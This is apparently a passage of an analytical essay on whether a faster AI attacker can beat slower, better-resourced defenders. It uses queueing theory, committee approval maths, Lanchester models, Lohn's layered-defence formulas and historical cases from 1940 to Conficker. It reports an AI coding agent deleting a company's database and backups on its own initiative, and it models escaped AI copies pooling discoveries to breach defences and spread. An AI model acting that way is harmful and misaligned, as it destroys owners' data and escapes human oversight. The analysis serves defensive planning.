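A rise in demand can suddenly lengthen the wait for a response team. Suppose that both the arrival of cases and the time each takes vary at random. If the team can finish an average of m cases a day and receives k, a standard result about queues gives an average wait of k/(m(m − k)) days before it starts on a new case. For a team that can finish one case a day, the wait is about ten hours with 0.3 new cases a day and nine days with 0.9, three times as many. If more than one case a day arrives, the backlog grows without limit. Total demand has probably not tripled, since AI agents account for only some intrusions, but a much smaller increase can leave an already busy team badly behind.

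If AI tools halved the time per case, the team with 0.9 new cases a day could finish two a day, and the average wait would fall from nine days to about ten hours. An organisation with its own staff would rarely gain as much from a tool that halved the work within a single response.

A coordinated attacker could also cause a shortage of responders deliberately. If it broke into 20 small companies on the same morning, and all of them called the same response team, which needs a day for each company, the last would wait about 19 days. The attacker might care about only one of the 20. Governments and large companies with their own responders are less exposed, unless they lend those responders out.

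### What a committee is for

Replacing a committee with one quick decision-maker, human or machine, has its own risks. Chertoff Group's *Inside the OpenAI–Hugging Face Agentic Breach* describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes car rental software. An AI coding agent ran into a credential problem and, on its own initiative, tried to fix it by deleting the company's main database and its backups. A rule that two people must approve the deletion of backups would probably have delayed the deletion by a few minutes and saved the data.

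Requiring more approvals blocks more harmful orders, but it also blocks more sound ones. Suppose each of the five approvers judges an order correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. If any one can approve, a harmful order goes through whenever at least one of them is mistaken, which happens 67% of the time. If three must approve, it goes through about 6% of the time, and if all five must, about 0.03%. Any-one approval passes almost all sound orders and three-of-five approval passes 94%, but unanimity passes only 33%, because a single mistaken refusal stops an order.

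Requiring approval from three of five members is the best compromise in this illustration. It takes 1.6 hours on average if nobody refuses, and somewhat longer if some do. Requiring unanimity is slower and stops most sound orders, so it is a poor rule for an emergency unless a harmful order would be catastrophic.

Some experimental evidence suggests that groups don't have to be slow. In two laboratory experiments published in 2005, the economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan had students make decisions alone and in groups of five. In one experiment, they had to notice when the mix of coloured balls in an urn had changed, and in the other they set interest rates for a simulated economy. The groups made better decisions on average than individuals did, and took no longer. Groups that needed unanimity were no slower than groups that decided by majority.

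The experiments measured delay by how much evidence the students waited for, rather than by time, and the members of each group were already in the same room with nothing else to do. They had no lawyers, no rival employers and no opponent trying to mislead them. The results therefore provide little evidence of how long it takes to assemble a crisis team or settle a dispute between ministries. But they suggest that committees' delays don't come mainly from people needing more evidence when they decide together. If so, keeping a small group on call, with the same information and the power to act, would remove much of the delay. New Zealand's privacy commissioner gave similar advice about planning in *Final report into Manage My Health inquiry a wake-up call for agencies* (2026), after a breach of patients' data.

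Groups are also harder to deceive if several members must approve a decision. An attacker that imitates a chief executive's voice on the phone can get a harmful order carried out at a company where one manager's approval is enough. If three of five managers must approve, it has to fool three people, who may check with one another. But an attacker that only wants to prevent a response has an easier task when the committee must be unanimous, because it needs to mislead or delay only one member.

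A committee can obtain cooperation that a lone decision-maker cannot. No company can order a rival to switch off its servers, and no ministry can order another country to do so. People who took part in a decision, or whose representatives did, are more likely to carry it out promptly and accept the losses. An order issued in ten minutes but delayed three days by legal challenges takes effect later than one that takes a day to agree and is then obeyed. This cooperation matters most for actions outside the defenders' own networks, which would be necessary if copies of the AI were widely scattered.

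The benefits of a group depend on its members making different mistakes, and AI tools can undermine that. Five people who read the same AI-written briefing will answer sooner than five who investigate separately. But if one briefing in ten wrongly recommended a harmful order so convincingly that everybody believed it, the chance of a harmful order passing under the three-of-five rule would rise from about 6% to about 15%. Even if the rule required unanimity, one in ten would pass. An attacker that could tamper with the briefing would no longer have to deceive three people separately.

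## Whether extra defences can offset extra speed

Even a well-organised committee usually decides more slowly than an AI attacker. The fourth premise of the tempo argument is that this difference in speed decides the conflict before the defenders' greater resources can affect the outcome. Mathematical models can test this premise by showing how many extra fighters or layers of security make up for a given shortfall in speed.

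### Rate of fire against numbers

During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote down equations for the losses in a battle. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives their main consequences. Let R be the number of defenders still fighting and G the number of attackers. Each attacker puts g defenders out of action per hour, and each defender puts r attackers out of action per hour. If every fighter can aim at any enemy, the numbers change at the rates

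dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting and how fast. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant. If this quantity starts positive, R can never reach zero, so the defenders win. A side's strength is therefore its rate of fire multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this result is called the square law.

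Suppose 100 attackers each disable one defender an hour, while a defender needs 100 hours to disable one attacker. The attackers' strength is 1 × 100², or 10,000. A thousand defenders have a strength of 0.01 × 1,000², which is also 10,000. The defenders therefore need ten times the numbers to match attackers who disable opponents 100 times as fast.

The linear law is much worse for the defenders. It applies when both sides fire at random into an area, so shots hit less often as fewer targets remain. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) gives the losses as dR/dt = −gRG and dG/dt = −rRG, which keeps rR − gG constant. The defenders then need 100 times as many fighters as the attackers, or 10,000 against the same 100. Lanchester reached a similar result for hand-to-hand combat, where a crowd cannot all fight one enemy at once.

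MacKay shows that a small but very effective force can produce something like the linear law even when both sides aim their fire. The few attackers find targets easily, but most of the defenders have nobody to shoot at, so part of their numerical advantage is wasted. With the 100 attackers and 1,000 defenders above, only 82 defenders remain in MacKay's model by the time the attackers have lost a quarter of their force. Under the square law, the same battle would be a draw.

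Neither law fits real battles well. In one analysis of many battles, reported by MacKay, strength depended on numbers raised to the power 0.7, rather than 2 or 1. At that power, the defenders would need about 720 times the numbers to match a side that fired 100 times as fast. But the best-fitting power varies so much between battles that MacKay thinks such models are of little use for predicting any particular battle.

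### Late and divided forces

Both laws assume that everyone starts fighting at once, so they leave out the delay that the tempo argument is about. In the square-law example, the attackers disable 100 defenders in every hour that the defenders spend deciding whether to fire. If the decision takes one hour, 900 defenders remain, with a strength of 8,100, and the attackers win with about 44 of their 100 fighters left. If it takes ten hours, the attackers disable all the defenders before any of them can fire.

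More defenders can make up for this delay. A force of 2,000 could lose 1,000 in ten hours and still fight the attackers to a draw. This works only if the number of attackers stays the same while the defenders deliberate.

Joining the battle in small groups also weakens a force. MacKay calculates that splitting a force into N equal groups that fight one after another divides its strength by N. If ten ministries each release 100 of the 1,000 defenders only after the previous group has lost, the attackers end the battle with about 95 of their 100 fighters. To force a draw while still fighting in ten successive groups, the defenders would need about 3,200 fighters instead of 1,000. Slow agreement can therefore waste most of a numerical advantage even if every fighter eventually takes part.

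### Why neither law describes a network

In Lanchester's equations, fighters who are knocked out stay out of action, but a company can restore a computer from a backup and an attacker can restart a copy of its software elsewhere. A captured computer may also start working for the attacker. *Malware Epidemics Effects in a Lanchester Conflict Model* (2018) combines Lanchester's equations with a model of infection. This requires several new quantities, including an infection rate, a slower patching rate for machines that are already infected, and separate start times for the malware attack and for patching.

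Having more computers can also make a network weaker. Most of a company's computers do nothing to remove an intruder, so having ten times as many may just give an attacker ten times as many ways in. If they all run the same faulty program, an attacker can disable them all at once. Laws that assume a steady exchange of losses don't account for this.

Military versions of the model also leave out how decisions are made. *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021) lets forces move between connected positions during a battle, but acknowledges that it represents the movement of resources "rather than the decision process". A high rate of fire is therefore a poor proxy for a fast decision cycle.

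### Lohn's layers

The model of layered defence in Andrew Lohn's *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) fits a network better. In this model, any single layer, such as a password, a firewall or a restriction on what an account may do, can eventually fail. Each layer only has to delay the intruder, which gives the defenders more time to find and remove it.

Let λ be the rate at which the defenders detect an intruder who is working on a layer, and τ the time the intruder needs to get past that layer. Lohn assumes that λ is constant, so the intruder is as easy to notice in its first minute as in its fiftieth. In a very short time Δ, it escapes detection with probability 1 − λΔ. Multiplying these probabilities together over the whole time τ gives e^(−λτ), where e is about 2.718. To get past n layers, the intruder has to do this n times, so it succeeds with probability

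e^(−λτn).

If there are N independent attacks, the probability that they all fail is (1 − e^(−λτn))^N. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − e^(−λτn))^N.

This formula combines two familiar claims about computer security, both listed in Lohn's review of the arguments on each side. The first is that defenders have an advantage because attackers must penetrate every defence, and the second is that attackers have an advantage because they need only one success. In the formula, the number of layers, n, represents the first, and the number of attacks, N, represents the second. Adding layers has much more effect than adding attacks, because each layer multiplies an attack's chance of success by e^(−λτ).

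Lohn calls the product λτ the defensive speed advantage. If detection takes an hour on average and the intruder needs an hour to get through each layer, λτ is 1, and the intruder gets past a layer undetected 37% of the time. It gets past 20 layers about twice in a billion attacks, so the chance that at least one of a million attacks succeeds is about 0.2%.

### When both sides speed up, and when only one does

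Suppose AI makes both sides a million times as fast. The defenders detect intruders a million times as quickly, but the intruders spend a millionth of the time on each layer, so λτ is still 1 and each attack is as likely to succeed as before. But attackers can now make a million times as many attacks in a year, and at least one of a trillion attacks is almost certain to succeed. To restore the old risk, the defenders need about 14 more layers, because e^14 is a little over a million.

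If the attacker alone becomes ten times faster, λτ falls to 0.1. An attack on 20 layers then succeeds with probability e^(−2), or about 14%, so about 135,000 of a million attacks would succeed. The defenders would need about 200 layers to reduce the risk to its previous level.

| Change | λτ | Attacks | Layers for a 0.2% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 million | 20 |
| Both sides a million times as fast | 1 | 1 trillion | 34 |
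| Attacker twice as fast | 0.5 | 1 million | 40 |
| Attacker ten times as fast | 0.1 | 1 million | 200 |
| Attacker ten times as fast, with ten times the attacks | 0.1 | 10 million | 223 |

Restoring the old risk therefore takes 20 extra layers when the attacker alone becomes twice as fast, but only 14 when both sides become a million times as fast. Until the defenders add those layers, the million-fold speedup leads to about 2,000 successful attacks, compared with about 45 when the attacker alone doubles its speed. Lohn's abstract says that small increases in defences can compensate for "exponential speedups", but this is true only of speed that both sides gain. The body of the paper says that the risk is more sensitive to relative speed. The tempo argument is about relative speed, so the abstract's result can answer it only if the defence speeds up as well.

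The relationship also helps defenders if only they speed up. If they detected intruders ten times as quickly while the attacker's speed stayed the same, two layers would protect as well as 20 did before.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to worry about absolute speed. It models unpatched software flaws as a queue. New flaws join it, and each leaves when somebody patches or exploits it. If AI quadruples the rates at which flaws are discovered, patched and exploited, the number waiting stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If everything except patching speeds up, exploits rise to 13.23. These figures should be somewhat higher, because in this model attackers eventually exploit every flaw that nobody patches. Subtracting patches from new flaws gives 2.5, 10 and 17.5,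 which follow the same pattern.

In the queue model, extra resources can also reduce successful exploits when defenders are able to use them. In another example, with 100 new flaws per unit of time, raising the defenders' patching capacity from 100 to 200 reduces successful exploits from 6.79 to 0.29. Spare capacity keeps the queue short, so attackers have few flaws to choose from.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents into attack-and-defence competitions, where each team tried to break into the other's computers while keeping its own services running. When defenders got credit only if their services still worked, there was no statistically significant difference between their success rate and the attackers' rate of initial entry. Defending agents often found and fixed a weakness before a multi-stage attack was finished. But each match lasted only 15 minutes, today's models are much stronger,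 and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the sides were equal. The contest also had no committee, so it represents the case in which both sides speed up.

Nobody has measured λτ for an AI attacker and a real company. The large speed ratios measured for single commands can't simply replace it, because an attacker that types 42 times as fast as a person may get past a layer of defence only three times as fast.

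### Attackers that learn

In the calculations so far, an attacker learns nothing from a failed attack. Lohn also considers attackers who keep what they have gained. Each attempt on a layer succeeds with probability p, and once an attacker has broken a layer, it can always get through that layer again. On average, it fails (1 − p)/p times before it breaks a layer. If the defenders notice each attempt with probability d, the chance that they miss all the attempts needed for n layers is roughly

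(1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p).

Once the defenders notice an attacker, they remove it and repair everything it has broken.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 layers of defence. Each attempt to breach a layer has a 5% chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 5% chance of being detected. An attacker fails about 285 times before getting through every layer, and the chance that the defenders miss all of those failures is less than one in two million. The chance that at least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds is about 4.4%. Doubling the number of attackers raises this to about 9%. Doubling the number of layers, the chance of detection or the number of attempts each layer takes instead reduces it from 4.4% to one or two in a hundred million.

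This formula doesn't include time, so a faster attacker makes its 285 attempts sooner but is just as likely to be detected on each one. Speed helps it only by letting it return more often after the defenders remove it.

Lohn assumes that attackers will not share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. This is reasonable for rival criminal gangs, but copies of one AI system would have reason to share, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did share. If the copies pool their discoveries and the defenders don't repair anything, the whole group needs only about 285 failures and loses about 14 copies to detection along the way. A group of 100,000 copies is almost certain to succeed.

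Sharing discoveries helps the copies more when repairs are slow. If the defenders repaired every broken layer as soon as they noticed one copy, the shared discoveries would be out of date and the copies would have to start again. But if repairs took an hour, and 1,000 copies each tried a different method on the same layer once a minute, they would probably pass all 15 layers in about 15 minutes, long before the first repair was finished.

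This calculation overestimates the attacker's chances if the copies think alike. If 1,000 copies can think of only 20 different methods for each layer, they break a given layer 64% of the time and all 15 layers only about 0.1% of the time. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) found that similarity among attackers helps the defence more than similarity among layers hurts it. An AI attacker might therefore gain more from using several different models than from making more copies of one.

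### Detecting an intruder is not removing it

In the 2025 model, detection ends the attack. At the Dutch institute, detection took 19 minutes but containment took about 28 hours. If λ measures how quickly defenders detect an intruder, one that needed 19 minutes for each of 20 layers would have a λτ of 1 and would succeed about twice in a billion attacks. If λ instead measures how quickly they remove the intruder, λτ is about 0.011 and the intruder succeeds about 80% of the time.

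Lohn's 2019 paper includes repair time in another version of the model, where the attacker keeps breaking layers while the defenders find and repair them. The number of broken layers rises until it equals the time the defenders take to find and repair a layer divided by the time the attacker takes to find and break one. If the defenders need ten hours and the attacker ten minutes, the defenders need more than 60 layers to keep any intact.

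Lohn found this result reassuring because it means that defenders can be slower than the attacker if they have enough layers. But the number of layers needed rises quickly with the number of attackers. Against ten attackers breaking the same set of layers, the defenders need more than 600. Lohn compares defending against many opponents to whack-a-mole and calls it untenable. Copies of an AI system that leave access open for each other are closer to this case than to the 2025 model, in which every attack must pass all the layers by itself.

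### Variable detection rates

Lohn chose a constant detection rate because he saw no general reason for an intruder to become easier or harder to notice over time. But an AI attacker may become easier to notice as it works faster, because it can set off more alarms in a given time. If getting past a layer takes 100 actions and each action has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm, the intruder's chance of passing unnoticed is about 37% whether it takes an hour or a second. A tenfold increase in the attacker's speed would then require no extra layers, provided the defenders could act on the alarm in time.

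However, a defence with a high average detection rate can still be weak if that rate varies between attacks. Suppose λτ is 1 for 99% of attacks but 0.1 for the remaining 1%, which arrive while the monitoring system is down. The average is still 0.991, but an attack on 20 layers now succeeds about once in 740 attempts, and 1,000 attacks have a 74% chance of at least one success.

Lohn points out that treating all layers as equally strong is cautious, because a mix of strong and weak layers with the same average gives better protection. But variation over time hurts the defenders when all the layers weaken together, as on a night when nobody is watching.

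Yun and colleagues examined 4,410 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found that very long patching times were much more common than in an exponential distribution, which a constant patching rate would produce. Patching software is different from detecting an intruder, but both depend on busy people, and an attacker with many targets can look for those with the longest delays.

### Layers that fail together

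Multiplying the layers' chances of failure, as the formula does, is correct only if the layers fail independently. Two security products may rely on the same list of suspicious files, so an intruder that fools one will probably fool the other. Lohn's 2019 paper accounts for this with a dependence factor, which multiplies the chance of failure once for each layer after the first. With a factor of 1.5, the chance that a million attacks will defeat the original 20 layers rises from 0.2% to about 99%. The defenders then need 33 layers to get back to 0.2%.

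More layers do not help against a flaw that bypasses all of them. If there is a 1% chance that such a flaw exists and the attacker will find it, the risk cannot fall below 1%, even with 200 layers. A stolen master password can have the same effect, as in the ransomware attack that Unit 42 investigated. Each additional security product may also increase the risk, since it usually needs broad access to the network and may have flaws of its own.

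A recent British test shows that AI can break into a carefully protected network. The UK's AI Security Institute built and hardened a simulated company network called Zero Energy, without planting a route for attackers to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models compromised it autonomously. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra and describes Zero Energy as the institute's most difficult test network so far. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

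The test suggests that defenders should be cautious about the numbers they put into Lohn's formula. A company with 20 security products may have far fewer than 20 independent layers, and a capable model can look for the places where the products overlap. The test does not refute the formula itself, which assumes that every layer can be broken.

### More copies or better ones

An attacker can use extra computing power to run more copies. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost. In Lohn's model, however, running more copies helps the attacker little against a single well-defended target. When λτ is 1, the defenders can offset a hundredfold increase in attacks by adding about five layers of defence.

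The attacker may do better by giving each copy more computing power. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, says computing power improves performance on complex cyber tasks as well as helping to train stronger models. If this halves the time a copy needs for each layer, the defenders need 40 layers instead of 20 to compensate. Against the original 20 layers, halving that time helps the attacker as much as making about 22,000 times as many attacks.

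Extra copies help an attacker much more if it doesn't care which target it breaks into. An escaped AI system looking for servers could ignore a bank with 20 layers and attack a small company with five. If λτ is 1, a single attack on five layers succeeds about 0.7% of the time, so at least one of 1,000 attacks would almost certainly succeed. The bank's extra layers protect the bank but do little to stop the attacker from growing.

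That growth puts the defenders under time pressure even if λτ stays the same. A million-fold increase in attacks takes about 20 doublings. If the attacker's copies double every month, a defender has 20 months to add the 14 layers that keep its risk at the old level. If they double every day, it has 20 days. Most large companies could probably meet the 20-month deadline, but few could choose, buy and install a new layer of security every day and a half.

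## Earlier contests between a faster side and a richer side

In 1940 and 1941 Germany and Japan attacked opponents who had comparable or greater resources but reacted more slowly. They won major victories at first, but only the attack on France forced its main target out of the war. Speed seems to have decided these contests when the attacker could destroy or seize the defender's means of recovery before reserves arrived. Two computer worms, Slammer in 2003 and Conficker in 2008–09, provide a test of the same idea on networks.

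### France, 1940

Germany invaded France on May 10, 1940, and France signed an armistice on June 22. In *The Twenty Years Armistice and the “Mechanical Force”*, Ng counts about four million French, British, Belgian and Dutch troops against three million Germans, and 3,254 French tanks at the front against about 2,500 German ones. The best French tanks had thicker armour and better guns than the best German ones. France and Germany each had about 3,500 fighters and bombers.

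The Germans acted on orders much faster than the French. According to HistoryNet's review of *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, by the German army officer and historian Karl-Heinz Frieser, the Germans typically acted within minutes, while the French rarely did anything in less than two or three days. If "minutes" means half an hour and the French took two and a half days, the Germans were 120 times as fast. They had at least 12 times as many trained radio operators, and their commanders led from near the front. General Maxime Weygand, who took over the French army during the campaign, had one telephone at his headquarters, and its operator went to lunch from noon to two.

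The French historian Marc Bloch served as a staff officer in 1940 and wrote a memoir of the defeat that year. Understanding Society's *Strange defeat* (2022) quotes his remark that "the metronome at headquarters was always set at too slow a beat". According to a review of the memoir in The Spectator (1949), the high command withdrew so slowly that the Germans kept overrunning its headquarters. A headquarters that has to keep moving issues orders even later, so the faster side's advantage accumulated in this case, as the first premise of the tempo argument predicts.

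German troops crossed the river Meuse near Sedan on May 13, 1940. A French division there had tanks and infantry available that evening but did not counterattack until the next morning, when German tanks were already crossing a bridge that engineers had built overnight. A week later the Germans reached the Channel, about 230 kilometres away, and cut off the best Allied armies, which had advanced into Belgium. France had no central reserve to send into the gap because its commander, Maurice Gamelin, had committed it to the drive into the Netherlands.

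The German victory had limits. Ships evacuated about 338,000 Allied soldiers from Dunkirk, and the German army could not reach most of Britain's factories, its navy or its empire. France still had a fleet and territory in North Africa, and some of its leaders wanted to fight on from there. The French government chose an armistice instead, so the Germans won partly by persuading the defenders not to use what they had left.

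### How much of the collapse tempo explains

Ng puts more weight on where the French placed their troops. They thought tanks could not get through the Ardennes forest, so they left it to three of their worst divisions, and the main German attack came there. Ng thinks France probably lost the war because of this decision. Commanders also sent heavy tanks away from Sedan to relieve a fort on the Maginot Line, France's chain of border fortifications, while the Germans were about to break through some ten miles to the north. A faster headquarters with the same understanding of events might only have sent the tanks away sooner.

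The Germans had other advantages besides quick orders. *Maneuver and Breakthrough in 1940 France* (Jennings, 2024), a paper for the US Army's professional association, lists a deception that drew the best Allied armies into Belgium, dive bombers that did the work of slow-moving artillery, and extra trucks that carried 4,800 tons of supplies with the leading tank group. The trucks and bombers also increased the speed of the advance, because the tanks did not have to wait for fuel or artillery.

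Frieser stresses the role of chance in the German victory. According to HistoryNet's review of his account, the German staff expected to lose a long war and staked everything on one thrust, which the reviewer thinks a merely decent Allied performance should have stopped. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 accident or design* objects that some of the supposed luck was preparation, such as the radios that General Heinz Guderian had ordered for German tanks. Both can be right, since the Germans had prepared to move fast but needed French mistakes for that speed to be enough.

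The political scientist Stephen Biddle challenges explanations based on speed more generally. In *Military Power* (2004), he argues that battlefield results depend mainly on how armies use their forces, and less on numbers or technology. He says a good defence is deep, dispersed and well hidden, with large reserves behind it. He tests the theory on three battles. One was the German offensive of March 1918, which broke through British lines in northern France and advanced about 60 kilometres. Allied reserves, many of them arriving by train, stopped it within about two weeks. Another was Operation Goodwood in July 1944, in which a British force with far more tanks than the Germans gained only about ten kilometres against a deep defence.

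By Biddle's reasoning, the thin front at Sedan and the missing reserve mattered more in 1940 than slow orders did. Bloch similarly thought at the time that a few well-hidden groups with machine guns and anti-tank guns along the main roads could have badly hurt the invaders. Such groups could have started firing without waiting for headquarters.

The different explanations are more compatible than their authors suggest. The weak front let the Germans through, and the slow headquarters could not restore it before the Germans reached the sea. With a reserve in the right place, the same slow headquarters might have coped, as Allied headquarters did in 1918.

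Langlois-Berthelot (2026), in *Bloch's Mirror*, describes France's problem in 1940 as a failure to form a shared picture of events, not a lack of information. He claims that a decision cycle 10% to 20% faster than the opponent's is enough in many scenarios for a decisive tactical advantage. The short article does not describe the scenarios, so the figure is hard to judge. If the figure is right, the Germans were far faster than they needed to be that year, and something other than speed must explain why much the same army failed in the Soviet Union.

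### Reserves out of reach

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, with about three million soldiers and 3,500 tanks. The Red Army had roughly as many soldiers in the west and more than 20,000 tanks in all, though many were obsolete or in need of repair. In six months it lost about three million men killed, captured or missing, as the fast German advance again exploited an opponent's mistakes. Understanding Society attributes much of this disaster to Stalin, who had purged the officer corps, dismissed warnings of the invasion and issued orders that made manoeuvre impossible.

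On July 3, 1941, the German army's chief of staff, Franz Halder, wrote in his diary that the campaign against the Soviet Union had in effect been won in two weeks. On August 11 he wrote that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Some of the extra divisions had existed all along, but the Soviet Union was also forming new ones very quickly.

A steady supply of reserves can prolong a defence much more than one might expect. Suppose an attacker destroys 30 divisions a week and the defender starts with 200. Without reinforcements, the defender lasts less than seven weeks. If 20 new divisions arrive each week, the net loss is only ten a week, and the defender lasts 20 weeks. An invasion that began in late June would still be going on in November. If 30 arrived each week, the defender would never run out.

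The Germans also tried to take the places that produced those reserves. By November 1941 they held territory that had contained about 40% of the Soviet population and more than half of its steel production. But Soviet workers had moved about 1,500 factories east, and Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from the border, more than four times as far as the Channel was from Sedan. German trucks could supply a week's drive across France but not an advance that lasted months. The Red Army counterattacked outside Moscow on December 5, and the war went on until May 1945.

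The Soviet Union was richer than Germany on only some measures. In 1942 its economy was smaller than Germany's, yet it built more than twice as many tanks. It also received supplies from the United States and Britain, two countries the German army could not reach.

The American economy was about five times the size of Japan's when Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7, 1941. The aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships there, and within six months Japanese forces had taken Hong Kong, Malaya, Singapore, the Philippines, the Dutch East Indies and most of Burma.

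Japan's government was slow to decide. Its army, navy and civilian leaders argued for much of 1941 and held four conferences in front of the emperor between July and December. Once Japan attacked, it moved fast because its leaders had already finished arguing. An attacker led by a committee can therefore act as quickly as one led by a single person, provided that it can choose when the conflict begins.

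Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned Japan's prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in the years after that. His aircraft missed the American carriers, which were at sea, and left the base's fuel tanks and repair yards intact. In May 1942 those yards patched up the damaged carrier *Yorktown* in about three days. The ship fought in June at the Battle of Midway, where American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

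A more thorough attack on Pearl Harbor might have kept the carrier *Yorktown* out of the Battle of Midway, but it could not have damaged the shipyards on the American mainland. Those shipyards completed 17 large *Essex*-class carriers by the end of the war. Japan's leaders had hoped the Americans would negotiate rather than fight for years to recover distant territory. The surprise attack made negotiation much less likely, and Japan surrendered 44 months later.

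### A slow committee that won

The United States and Britain ran their part of the war through a committee, the Combined Chiefs of Staff, which first met in January 1942. Its members were the heads of the American armed forces and their British counterparts, or the representatives the British chiefs kept in Washington. They decided by agreement, not by vote, and referred disputes they could not settle to Roosevelt and Churchill.

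Their longest dispute was about when to invade France. In April 1942 the Americans proposed a landing in 1943, with a smaller one in 1942 if an emergency required it. The British accepted the idea in principle and then resisted it. In July the Allies settled on North Africa instead, and at the start of 1943 they chose Sicily as the next target. They did not agree on a target date for the landing in France until May 1943, 13 months after the proposal. The troops landed on June 6, 1944, another 13 months later.

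The Germans used the time before the Allied invasion to fortify the French coast, but they could not destroy the American factories and training camps that were producing the invasion force. They came closest to stopping the buildup by sinking ships that carried troops and supplies across the Atlantic, but by 1943 the Allies were building ships faster than they lost them.

The delay in invading France may even have helped. In August 1942 about 6,000 men raided the French port of Dieppe, and the Germans killed, wounded or captured more than half of them. A full invasion that year could have failed in the same way. But the delay also meant that German occupation lasted longer in western Europe, and the Red Army did most of the fighting against Germany in the meantime.

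Adolf Hitler could decide much faster than the Allied Combined Chiefs of Staff. He declared war on the United States four days after Pearl Harbor, with little consultation, and so added the world's largest economy to his enemies. A committee that had to hear from the officials responsible for fuel and steel might have asked for more time.

The Combined Chiefs are weaker evidence that committees can handle an emergency. They set priorities over months, while commanders in each theatre fought the battles and could return fire without waiting for Washington. That division of labour resembles Drexler's plan for machines to handle fast tactics while people choose strategy. Most importantly, the committee had time to decide slowly, because it began its work after the Soviet Union had survived the first German attack, and an ocean separated the alliance's main factories from the enemy.

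### Ten minutes in January 2003

Slammer was a worm, a program that copied itself between computers running a Microsoft database product. In *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), Moore, Paxson and colleagues found that the worm began spreading just before 05:30 UTC on Saturday, January 25, and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and considered this a minimum.

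The Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, so an infected machine could send copies to random addresses without waiting for a reply. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to wait for replies, and its infections doubled every 37 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) gives Slammer's early doubling time as 8.5 seconds. At that rate, growing from one infected machine to 75,000 would take about 16 doublings, or 2.3 minutes. In practice, the copies soon clogged the networks and slowed one another down.

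Many sites began blocking the Slammer worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick for people responding on a weekend. The blocking reduced the congestion, but almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. In the terms of the fourth premise, Slammer completed its whole plan before the defenders' first effective action.

Slammer was a crude worm that did nothing on the machines it infected except send out more copies of itself. It never adapted, and two programming errors impaired its random choice of addresses. The traffic it generated still caused flight cancellations, put cash machines out of action and disrupted the emergency services' data terminals in Bellevue, Washington. But the worm existed only in a computer's memory, so restarting the machine removed it, and a patch that Microsoft had released the previous year prevented infection.

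Slammer reached the machines before their owners could protect them, but it left the owners able to recover. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, told SpaceDaily that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives. Owners would then have needed backups, and the lasting damage would have depended on whether the worm could reach them.

Moore and colleagues worried more about a worm that stopped spreading once it had infected everything it could. Such a worm would spread quickly for ten minutes and then hide. They thought defenders would have needed hours or days to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines.

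### A coalition against Conficker

Conficker, another worm for Microsoft systems, appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of computers. To keep control of them, its author programmed them to generate a list of 250 web addresses every day and check them for new instructions. The author needed to own only one address on one day, so the defenders had to block all 250 every day.

The volunteers who took on this task called themselves the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes them as a coalition of software companies, researchers and the organisations that register web addresses. Large-scale coordination began about ten weeks after the worm appeared. By February 12, 2009, the group had registered every address for the next ten days.

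The defenders could respond because the addresses changed daily but predictably. Researchers worked out the formula that produced the lists, so the defenders could calculate them in advance. A fast change does not stop defenders from responding if they can predict it.

Four days after the group announced itself, a new version of the worm appeared that could receive updates without the listed addresses. A further version, released around the end of February, was due to generate 50,000 addresses a day from April 1, under more than 100 national and other domains. The group had less than three weeks to get help from over 100 countries. Chinese authorities had cooperated quickly over the earlier lists, but some registries wanted court orders or feared breaking local laws. The group's mailing list grew to at least 300 people, too many to make decisions, so the members split into subgroups.

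The group missed two addresses in March, which let more machines upgrade to the new version. In all, nearly a million upgraded. But on April 1 the group blocked every address on the list.

The longer list made the defenders more likely to miss an address but made each miss much less useful to the author. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses, so one missed address would have reached about 1% of the machines that day. One missed address from the old list could have reached all of them.

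A week later the author sent an update directly between infected machines, bypassing the blocked addresses. It installed a program that sent spam and another that tried to sell fake antivirus software, then removed itself on May 3. The author released no further version, and the attack on the internet's infrastructure that many experts had feared did not happen.

It is uncertain how much credit the coalition deserves. The Rendon Group interviewed 15 coalition members, who had reason to judge the coalition favorably. The worm's author may have lost interest, been scared off by the publicity or never planned anything worse. The coalition also blocked most of the author's routes to the infected machines but failed to clean them. A year after the worm appeared, between five and thirteen million computers still carried its early versions.

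The coalition survived its slow start partly because the human author needed days or weeks to produce each new version. An AI attacker might issue a new formula every few hours, and a group that needed weeks to recruit registries could not keep up by the same method.

### Testing the condition

These contests suggest that speed decides the outcome if the attacker can destroy or seize what the defender would use to recover before the defender's reserves arrive and take effect.

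| Contest | Means of recovery | Did the attacker take them in time? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
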